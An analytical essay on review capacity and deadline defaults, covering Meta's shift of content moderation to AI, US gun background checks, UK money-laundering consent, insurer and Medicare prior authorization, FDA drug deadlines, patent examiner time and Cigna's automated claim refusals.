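AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% in that title refers to review work, not staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aimed to give AI more than 90% of the review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. If people were still doing half of the review for one of those kinds, they would keep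 at most a fifth of that work.

In November, employees told the Guardian that some moderation groups had become "skeleton teams". Cuts reached half or two-thirds of the staff in places, according to the Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the employees also said the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected.

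### Do better models explain the cuts?

Meta argues that the new models do the work better. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company gives a model a task only after the model has consistently beaten existing methods in tests. In early trials, one system caught more than twice as many adult solicitation posts as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The models also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older systems covered about 80 languages.

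In its reply to the Guardian, Meta gave smaller average figures across its tests, with the AI making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations. These results are plausible because language models have improved so much and people have always made many errors in this work. Heer quotes another writer's argument that replacing reviewers also spares them from looking at traumatic material all day.

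But an average error rate can hide large differences between languages. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions in each of two languages, and 90% of posts are in the first. If the AI makes 80 mistakes per 1,000 in the first language and 150 in the second, its overall rate is 87, or 13% lower than the reviewers'. Speakers of the second language would see 50% more mistakes than with reviewers. That would fit both Meta's test results and its employees' complaints.

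The tests also compare AI with people, which is the right comparison only if a platform must choose one or the other. Under the earlier arrangement, software handled the clear cases and reviewers handled the doubtful ones. A fairer test would compare the new models alone with the same models plus reviewers for the posts the models classify with the lowest confidence. Meta still has people make some decisions of this kind, including the final decision on appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled.

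The published error rates are mostly good for Meta. Precision on Instagram, the share of removals that were correct, rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Facebook's precision stayed close to 91%. If the cuts had badly damaged decisions overall, precision should have dropped, as YouTube's accuracy did in 2020. But the figures end in June, when AI did about half of the work, so they don't cover the November conditions that the employees described.

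It is less clear how much violating content the systems missed. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.10% of views to 0.07%, which Meta credits to language models, while that of violent content rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%, which Meta attributes to world events. Meanwhile, Meta had started using AI to measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The new way of labelling the sample could account for part of either change, and a model that misses a violation when moderating may also miss it when measuring.

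Reinstatement rates are a good independent check if a person decides the appeals. In the later quarter, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos, more than in early 2020, and reinstated only 15% of those appealed, so heavy automation and a low reinstatement rate can go together. Senior reviewers who had not made the original decision handled these appeals, which makes the low rate more informative than Instagram's was when nobody could appeal. But YouTube's reviewers had returned by then, so the rate does not show that it could manage with fewer people.

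The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a way to test the link between staffing and accuracy. It requires the largest platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, to report twice a year how many moderators they have for each EU language. They must also publish error rates for their automated tools, the number of decisions they reverse after complaints, and their median time to decide those complaints. If wrongful removals rise only in Polish after a platform halves its Polish-language moderators but keeps its German-language ones, the cut is the likely cause. If wrongful removals fall in both languages, better models are the more convincing explanation. This comparison works only if the platform also breaks down its errors by language.

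Meta may have cut reviewers both to save money and because it believed its models worked as well. Because Meta tested the models before reducing its staff, the order of events supports its account more than it supported the case for YouTube's software in 2020. A few unnamed employees reported disbanded teams and poor results outside English, which suggests that some cuts went further than the tests justified. However, these employees may know only their own part of the company.

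## Gun background checks and other reviews with a deadline: what happens when time runs out

A social media post that no reviewer reaches stays online, because the platform has not promised an answer by any particular day. Other reviews have a legal deadline, and lawmakers have to choose a default outcome for cases that are still waiting when it passes. When reviewers are short of time, this choice can affect more people than the review threshold does. There are four main options:

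- Approve the case. A US gun dealer may complete a sale if the background check is still unfinished after three business days.
- Refuse it. If a private Medicare plan is late in deciding whether to cover a treatment, the delay counts as a refusal.
- Keep holding it. California's unemployment agency left many claims unpaid until someone reviewed them, however long that took.
- Pass it to a higher body. Some health plans that are late in deciding an appeal must send it to an outside reviewer.

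### A five-day queue and a three-day limit

In the earlier example, reviewers finish 1,200 cases a day, so a backlog of 6,000 means a five-day wait. Suppose another 1,200 cases arrive each day and the limit is three days. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival and leave expired ones in the queue, they reach every new case two days too late. The backlog stays at 6,000, so this continues indefinitely.

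Dropping the expired cases solves the problem without any new staff. About 2,400 cases leave the queue, the remaining 3,600 take three days to review, and new cases get a decision just before the limit. If reviewers instead took the newest cases first, new cases would get an answer the same day, but the backlog would lapse, including the 3,600 cases that reviewers could still have decided in time.

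If 1,500 cases arrive each day, 300 a day will lapse in the long run, whatever order reviewers take them in. The order only determines which cases lapse. If reviewers start with the riskiest, the least risky will lapse, much as they would under a capacity-bound threshold.

Extending the deadline doesn't help for long either. Suppose the limit rises from three days to ten, and reviewers drop expired cases and take the rest in order of arrival. Lapses stop for 35 days while the queue grows, then return to 300 a day. A longer deadline helps more when reviewers are waiting for someone else to send a document, since that wait takes little of their time.

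### How the gun check works

The Brady Act of 1993 required a national system that dealers could use to check whether a buyer may legally have a gun. The FBI has run it since November 1998 as the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). In some states, a state agency handles some or all of the checks.

The Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 and Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2022* (2024), a proposed rule, describes the gun background check process. The dealer sends the buyer's name, date of birth and other details. Within seconds, the system searches three databases, which hold warrants and protection orders, criminal histories, and the names of people already known to be barred from buying guns. If it finds nothing, the sale can proceed. If it finds a record that clearly bars the buyer, the FBI denies the sale.

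Some records don't show whether the buyer is barred from having a gun. An arrest may have no recorded outcome, for example, so an examiner has to find out whether it led to a conviction. The FBI marks the check as delayed, and the dealer must wait. If there is still no answer after three business days, federal law no longer forbids the sale, although the dealer can still refuse it. The FBI continues its research and can deny the purchase later.

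NSSF (2021), the gun industry's trade association, reports that the system cleared 89.44% of checks immediately in 2019. Of the remaining checks, a little over 10% of the total, the FBI resolved 88% within three business days and 94% within ten days. The three-day rule therefore affected only a small share of sales.

### Checks that ran past the deadline

Gun sales rose sharply in 2020. The FBI and state agencies received 25.0 million applications for gun purchases and permits that year and 22.4 million in 2021, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025). NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time* reports from FBI data that 1,002,274 of the FBI's checks took longer than three business days over the two years. That was 4.2% of its checks, the highest share since at least 2014.

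The FBI eventually finished about a quarter of these late checks. It found that 11,564 people had bought guns before the check showed that they were barred. The industry's figures for 2019 look very different:

| | 2019, based on NSSF | 2020–21, based on NBC News |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks that ran past three business days | About 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Share of those late checks that the FBI never resolved | About 6% | About 75% |

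The surge could explain the first difference but probably not the second. NSSF's percentages would leave fewer than 10,000 checks a year unresolved at the FBI's 2020–21 volume of about 12 million checks a year. But Giffords' *Retaining Records of Default Proceeds* (2020), a memo from a gun control group, refers to hundreds of thousands of incomplete checks every year. NSSF's fact sheet also gives two figures for the share of delayed checks that the FBI resolves, 98% and more than 99%. NBC's numbers are more reliable because they are FBI counts.

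The late checks were also riskier than average. Assuming the FBI finished about 250,000 of them, 4.6% involved a barred person who had already bought a gun. The share of barred applicants was probably higher, since some never collected a gun. By comparison, the FBI denied about 1% of all checks from 2008 to 2014, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, DOJ OIG (2016). A higher rate would be expected when the automatic search sends only doubtful cases to examiners, and it means the default approves cases from the group that most needed human review.

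If the 750,000 unfinished checks had the same 4.6% rate, they would include nearly 35,000 more barred buyers. The true number could be much lower, because a check is easier to finish when a disqualifying record turns up. Nobody can count them now because an FBI regulation requires incomplete records to be destroyed within 90 days, according to Giffords.

A late denial also creates work for another agency. The FBI passes the buyer's name to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which is responsible for promptly retrieving the gun, according to an earlier review by DOJ OIG. There were 11,564 such cases in 2020 and 2021, or about 16 a day. In each one, ATF had to look for a gun and its owner, which an examiner might have prevented by deciding before the deadline.

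### Missing staff or missing records?

In 2019, before the surge, an FBI employee told federal watchdogs that the bureau had understaffed the background check system and was failing to complete checks before sales as a result. Empower Oversight (2024), a group that represents whistleblowers, describes the complaint in a letter alleging that the FBI retaliated against the employee. The staffing complaint is one person's allegation, but its timing suggests that the pandemic was not the only cause of the shortage.

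The larger share of late checks during the surge also suggests that examiner capacity was a factor. If missing court records were the only problem, late checks should have increased roughly in proportion to sales. However, many courthouses and record offices closed or cut their hours in 2020, so examiners probably waited longer for answers too. The published figures do not separate the effect of these closures from that of limited capacity.

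Some delays would have happened no matter how many examiners there were. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department did not always send case outcomes to the FBI and was slow to answer the FBI's questions, according to HSToday. The Coast Guard, which is part of the department, had not always reported dishonorable discharges, which bar a person from buying a gun.

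The best-known lapsed check resulted more from a bad record than from a shortage of examiners. In April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. The FBI's search found a recent drug arrest, but the record listed the wrong police agency. An examiner asked the wrong offices for the report and never reached the police department that had it. According to the FBI's director at the time, the report contained an admission of drug possession that would have barred the sale. Three business days passed, and the dealer sold Roof the gun. In June, Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston.

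The FBI still had not found the report two months after the sale, so a somewhat longer deadline would probably not have stopped Roof. Better access to records might have stopped him. The inspector general found in a 2016 audit that the background check did not cover some records in N-DEx, a national database, according to Courthouse News. Holding the sale by default until someone cleared it would also have stopped Roof, however poor the record was.

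Supporters of gun rights have a serious objection to that default, because it would let the government block a legal purchase indefinitely by failing to act. In 2020 and 2021, it would have stopped the 11,564 barred buyers but also left around 750,000 people with no decision, most of them probably entitled to buy a gun. Congress chose the three-day limit deliberately, and the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* notes that some people object to the word "loophole" for gaps in gun law that Congress left on purpose.

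### Up to ten days for buyers under 21

In 2022, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act changed the deadline for gun buyers under 21. For these buyers, the FBI must also contact the state or local office that keeps juvenile or criminal records, the one that keeps mental health records, and the local police. If there is reason to investigate a possible juvenile record further, the dealer must wait up to ten business days from the start of the check.

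The Department of Justice counts a local office's failure to reply within three business days as such a reason. If the office doesn't reply, the sale therefore stays on hold on the third day but may go ahead after the tenth.

Offices sometimes fail to reply for legal reasons rather than for lack of staff. More than half of the states and territories have laws against sharing juvenile justice or mental health records, and many offices there do not answer each request. The department proposed letting states file a general statement that the law prevents them from sharing records, so that a missing reply would no longer extend the wait. It also proposed giving dealers a new status when the FBI knows of no reason to bar the buyer but at least one office has not answered or cannot. This would be more accurate than telling the dealer to proceed, which implies that every office has replied.

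The extra checks find barred buyers. By early January 2024 they had contributed to more than 1,900 denials, 527 of them based solely on information from the additional offices, according to the Boerne Star, a Texas newspaper. The Department of Justice reported more than 200,000 enhanced checks since October 2022, so roughly one in 380 led to a denial that the ordinary search would have missed. The new sources probably contributed more to these denials than the longer deadline did, because most offices that reply do so within three business days.

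The *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025*, introduced in the House in June 2025, would extend the limit to at least ten business days for everyone. If NSSF's 2019 percentages are right, a limit of about ten days would cut the share of delayed checks that lapse from 12% to 6%. The longer limit would help less during a long surge, because waiting times would eventually grow to use up the extra days.

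The load from gun sales has fallen since 2020. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* reports 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from a record 39.3 million. These totals exceed the number of applications because they include other checks, such as repeat checks on people with gun permits. If the FBI has kept its examiners, fewer checks should now run late.

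A new kind of request could add some work back. Since November 27, 2026, dealers have been able to use the system to check employees who handle guns. These checks are voluntary, but Parsons (2026), in *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*, argues that every dealer should check staff before hiring them and once a year afterwards. In May 2026, ATF proposed doubling the time allowed for completing a sale after a check, from 30 days to 60. That would give buyers longer to collect a gun without a new check, but it would not give examiners more time before the default applies.

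### UK banks that ask permission to make a payment

British law also treats silence as approval, but it lets the authorities get more time. A bank could be guilty of money laundering if it makes a payment that it suspects involves the proceeds of crime. It can protect itself by first asking the National Crime Agency for consent, in a request known as a defence against money laundering. If the agency does not reply within seven working days, the bank can treat that as consent.

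If the agency refuses in time, a second period of 31 days begins. Investigators must obtain a court order against the money within that period, or the bank may make the payment. They can ask a judge for an extension if the case is complicated. Applications for these extensions doubled to 151 in 2024–25, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Investigators must explain to the judge why they need longer, so an extension is harder to use as a routine answer to a shortage of staff.

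The agency received about 83,000 requests in 2021–22 and refused just over 2,000, or 2.4%, many of which it later granted, according to Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023). The refusal rate could be low because banks ask about many harmless payments, since a request takes little effort and protects them from prosecution. It could also be low because reviewers have too little time to build a case for refusal.

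More recent figures suggest that reviewers are keeping up. The average decision took 2.8 days in 2024–25, down from 3.11 the year before, according to AAT Comment, an accountancy publication. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports 57,666 requests and a record £382.6 million denied to suspected criminals. According to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024), refusals rose by 61% in 2023–24 in cases police were not already investigating, so reviewers were finding suspicious payments themselves as well as confirming what the police knew.

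The improvement is hard to credit to staffing alone. The agency added many staff around 2022, but in 2023 the government also raised to £1,000 the value below which banks can handle some payments without asking. Requests in 2024–25 were about 31% below the 2021–22 level. The 2.8-day average also gives little indication of how many requests reached the seventh working day without an answer. To find out, the agency would have to count deemed consents separately from consents that a reviewer decided to give.

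### Late decisions in health insurance

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides Medicare, the US government's health coverage for older and disabled people. They often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. Plans generally had 14 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, according to a 2024 *MA appeal chart*. From January 2026, a federal rule shortened the 14 days to seven for most of these requests.

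If the plan misses the deadline, the delay itself "constitutes an adverse organization determination and may be appealed", under the regulation published by FindLaw. The patient can therefore appeal instead of waiting indefinitely. But the patient has to know that the deadline has passed and start the appeal, usually while ill, and the first appeal goes back to the same plan.

Missing a deadline can have a different result at the second stage. Certain plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, must send an appeal about Medicare benefits to an independent reviewer if they are late in deciding it, according to the rules published by FindLaw. The patient does not have to do anything, and the plan no longer controls the decision.

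Some states, including Michigan and Kentucky, go further with the private insurers they regulate and treat a request for prior approval as granted if the insurer misses the deadline. These laws do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

An invented example shows how much the default can matter to an insurer. The insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and has enough reviewers for 800. The average treatment costs $2,000, a review costs $50, and reviewers would refuse 10% of requests if they checked them properly. Of the 200 requests that lapse each day, 180 should be approved and 20 refused. Suppose that when a late decision counts as a refusal, half of the 180 patients who should be approved appeal and win, and the 20 who should be refused get nothing.

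| If a late decision counts as | Treatment paid for without extra reviewers | Treatment and review costs with enough reviewers | Effect of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | $400,000 a day | $370,000 a day | Saves $30,000 |
| Refusal | $180,000 a day | $370,000 a day | Costs $190,000 |

The insurer saves money by hiring reviewers if the default is approval, but by leaving the posts empty if the default is refusal. In the second case, 90 patients a day go without treatment they should have had. Regulators can penalize plans that miss the deadline, and untreated illness may cost the insurer more later, but those costs have to be large to offset the saving.

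Automatic approval has drawbacks too. An insurer about to miss the deadline can refuse in a hurry or ask the doctor for more documents. Some patients will also receive treatment that doesn't help them, and everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. The insurer can avoid much of this, and reduce its reviewers' workload without hiring anyone, by dropping the approval requirement for treatments it almost never refuses.

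### Who notices when reviewers are missing

Public agencies don't profit from a lapse as an insurer can, but what happens when time runs out still affects how much pressure they face to hire. When a gun check lapses, the buyer gets the gun and the dealer makes the sale, so neither has a reason to complain. The people at risk are future victims, and almost none of them will learn that a check was unfinished. The government agreed in 2021 to pay $88 million to survivors and victims' families of the Charleston shooting, but only after nine deaths and years of litigation.

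Holding cases produces complaints much sooner. Unemployed Californians knew they had not been paid, and they told their representatives. The governor appointed an outside team within months of the surge. Holding cases by default therefore puts the burden on applicants, who may have done nothing wrong, but it makes a shortage of reviewers hard to ignore.

Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, called in *Background Check Loopholes* (2020) for an end to sales without a completed check. If Congress banned these sales but did not fund more examiners, the burden of slow checks would shift from potential victims to legal buyers, who would have to wait longer. Legal buyers would probably complain more effectively than potential victims do, which might lead to more funding or to pressure on examiners to clear doubtful buyers quickly.

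Passing late cases to a higher body makes sense if that body has spare capacity. Otherwise the backlog just moves there. The first reviewers may also let their hardest cases run past the deadline, unless their organisation has to pay for the second review.

### When the reviewing agency pays for being late

Another approach is to penalize the agency itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines this way. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more staff, in return for deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. When a review runs late, the drug is neither approved nor refused, but if the FDA misses too many deadlines, it risks losing the fees that pay its reviewers.

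In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. With the six-month deadline in force, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month twelve to month ten when Congress moved the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

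They then tracked 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high. These figures are adjusted for the disease the drug treats, whether it had priority status and how many drugs the company had already had approved.

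These ratios come from small numbers of drugs. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found severe safety problems in 14% of 97 drugs approved near the deadline (about 14 drugs) and 3% of 216 others (about seven), according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. FDA officials disputed the study. Carpenter said at the time that nobody could point to a particular drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

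Reviewers may also approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been even more doubtful. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that time pressure cuts short the last stage of a review, when the agency and the company agree on the label's warnings and the plans for managing risks. A drug can deserve approval and still cause harm if its label leaves out a warning.

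The researchers acknowledge that the deadlines may still have been worthwhile, because patients got useful drugs sooner and the fees paid for more reviewers. But people can see a missed deadline the next day and may not discover a poor decision for years. An agency that faces penalties for lateness can use its own records to check for rushed work, by comparing the rate of errors discovered later in cases it finished just before the deadline with the rate in cases it finished earlier.

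## Insurance doctors and patent examiners: less time for each case

FDA staff have to judge every drug application, so the agency can't approve some unread when its reviewers are busy. Where a person must sign every decision, the deferral rate stays at 100%, and a shortage of reviewers means less time for each case.

Suppose the company in the earlier example is an insurer. Its system proposes refusals, and the law requires a reviewer to approve each one. The same 20 reviewers can spend six minutes on each refusal if the system proposes 1,200 a day, but only three minutes if it proposes 2,400. The insurer can truthfully report a review rate of 100% in both cases.

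The harm depends on how many errors reviewers miss when they hurry. Suppose one proposed refusal in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones in six minutes but only 50% in three. At 1,200 cases a day and six minutes each, 24 wrong refusals go out daily. At 2,400 cases and three minutes each, 120 go out, five times as many.

A review threshold could do better than that. If the riskiest 1,200 cases contain 200 of the 240 wrong refusals, reviewers who spent six minutes on each of those cases and ignored the rest would catch 160 errors and miss 80. Reviewers who have to sign everything may already work this way, skimming the cases that look safe and each applying their own unrecorded threshold.

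### Patent examiners lose hours when they are promoted

The US Patent Office sets the hours an examiner should spend on an application and cuts them when the examiner is promoted. These cuts are a better test of whether lost time causes errors than a comparison of fast and slow reviewers, because the fast ones may be more skilled or have easier cases.

Patent examiners work without an automated system but under the same constraint, since they have to decide every application. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications ("prior art") to see whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Since a grant takes almost no work to justify, unlike a rejection, examiners who are short of time should grant more patents.

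Frakes and Wasserman tested this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, using more than a million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners, mostly between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search, the written decision and any replies to the applicant. The Patent Office allows more time for applications in complex fields and less time for examiners at higher federal pay grades (the examiners here range from GS-7 to GS-14). It enforces these allowances through a quota of work credits, which it checks every two weeks.

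The researchers followed examiners through successive promotions and compared each one's decisions at different grades. The table gives the hours allowed in a simple field and a complex one, and the rise in the share of applications granted, in percentage points. The last column also adjusts for years of service.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise adjusted for experience |
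|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The Patent Office granted 68% of all the applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate is large. The rise occurs when examiners have roughly half as much time for each application.

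Examiners also appear to search less. On average, 55% of a patent's prior-art references came from the examiner rather than the applicant. That share fell by 5.1 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2.0 points after adjusting for experience. The measure is rough because it covers only applications that became patents, and that group changes as examiners grant more.

The change in the reasons for rejection is more telling. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. Obviousness made up 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by about five percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14, with or without the adjustment for experience.

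### Other explanations for the extra patents

A promotion changes more than the hours allowed. Frakes and Wasserman considered several other reasons why promoted examiners might grant more patents:

- **Experience.** Examiners might grant more as they get older in the job. But grant rates jumped at each promotion and then tended to fall as examiners stayed at the same grade. After about nine years at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than five points below its level just after the promotion.
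- **Pay.** Examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in hours. If higher pay made them more lenient, grant rates would have kept rising between promotions.
- **Easier applications.** Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random. The share from large companies and the share already filed abroad barely changed at the higher grades.
- **Promotion as a reward for granting.** Examiners who rose quickly had lower underlying grant rates than those who rose slowly.

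Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which gave no such power, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. Lack of time is a simpler explanation, because supervisors would have had to relax their checks at each promotion and then gradually tighten them again, and this would have had to affect obviousness rejections more than the others.

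To check whether the extra patents were sound, the researchers looked at 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. These results suggest that the extra patents were weaker than average, although foreign decisions are an imperfect guide to whether a US patent is valid.

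The authors estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7, the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. A GS-14 examiner would spend 19.7 hours on an application instead of 10.2 and finish about half as many, so the patent office would need more staff to keep up. The authors calculate that savings on later patent lawsuits would more than cover the extra pay, but they don't claim to know the best number of hours.

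The study gives strong evidence that a binding time limit pushes decisions towards the option that takes less work. The effect won't be the same size for insurance doctors, who may have minutes or seconds for a case where a patent examiner has hours. Its direction may also reverse, because when software has already prepared a refusal, the easiest thing for a doctor to do is sign it.

### Cigna's refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds

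Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient has had a test or treatment, software compares it with the diagnosis on the bill. Cigna pays automatically if the two match under its rules, and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors, called medical directors. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

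In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At five minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. Former employees said that doctors signed off on refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

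Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds. But the documents also list each doctor's number of cases, and one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. If she had spent 160 hours a month on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This assumes that the column headed "PxDx" counts refusals, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

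The system's origin helps explain why the reviews are so short. Refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor reading it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims unread. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to PxDx would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. The refusals saved money only because the doctor's part cost almost nothing. If each had needed a $200 review, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million, and Cigna would have done better to keep paying for the test.

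Cigna designed a process that needed very few doctors, whereas California ran short of adjudicators during a surge. There is still strong evidence that the cost of reviewers' time shaped Cigna's process, because the person who led the design gave that reason.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software that doesn't use AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically. Refusals through PxDx make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. A doctor's office can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit, and patients who used a provider in Cigna's network should not get a bill. Cigna also says the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says doctors review the mismatched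 claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time.

This defence of the software is partly fair, since a vitamin D test without a listed reason may well be unnecessary and checking a code against a list takes seconds. But a doctor who only repeats the software's check adds nothing. To find out whether the patient needed the test, the doctor would have to open the file. One patient, himself a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor then read his records and found the test justified. The result had confirmed a deficiency.

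Such corrections are probably rare, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. The error rate among the other 95% is unknown. Some will have had no grounds for an appeal, while others will have paid a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of making one.

Time pressure at Cigna may not be limited to PxDx. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that the company tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on coverage decisions. Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years, said that her managers told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses, such as the wrong body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which avoided an almost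 certain refusal. This is one doctor's account, but a reviewer would find such errors only by reading the file.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let two of their claims proceed, one for breach of the company's duty to plan members and one for unfair competition. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed a claim for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

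That ruling decided only whether the patients had a plausible case. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no average of its own. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), so the patients' lawyers may be able to test the figure. In that filing, both sides asked for arguments over whether the case can cover all affected patients to run from October 2026 to March 2027. The existing order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

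### Medicare's pilot with AI companies

Traditional Medicare, unlike private Medicare plans, has rarely made doctors ask for approval before a treatment. On January 1, 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private technology companies handle the requests and may use AI.

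Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every refusal. New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had to give a first decision within three days. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce their pay.

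Because only refusals need a clinician, a shortage of clinicians could in principle help patients. Suppose a contractor has four clinicians who each review cases for six hours a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Together they can review 96 proposed refusals a day. If the software proposes 300 refusals, the contractor can approve the other 204 requests, miss the deadline on them, or spend less than five minutes on each of the 300. If it approves them, it loses its share of the savings, and if it misses the deadline, it can get a warning from Medicare, but shortening the reviews brings no immediate penalty.

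Medicare did send warnings. In February 2026 it told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Zyter, Arizona's contractor, had sent no decision letters; Ohio's contractor had not opened its online portal on time; and Washington's had sent blank or incomplete letters. Medicare also questioned the pattern of refusals in Washington. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a short start-up period, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

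These letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued for them. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that an earlier release of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and refusals and includes reports of harm to patients. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports similar accounts from doctors and patients, including the description "horrendous." An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

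The delays are well documented, but their link to reviewer numbers is not. Hanson notes that the contractors' letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The letters mostly describe software and paperwork failures in the first three months, and a case awaiting a letter may already have had its clinical review. Judging whether the clinicians' reviews are real would require Medicare to publish how many clinicians each contractor has, how many refusals they sign, and how often they overrule the software.

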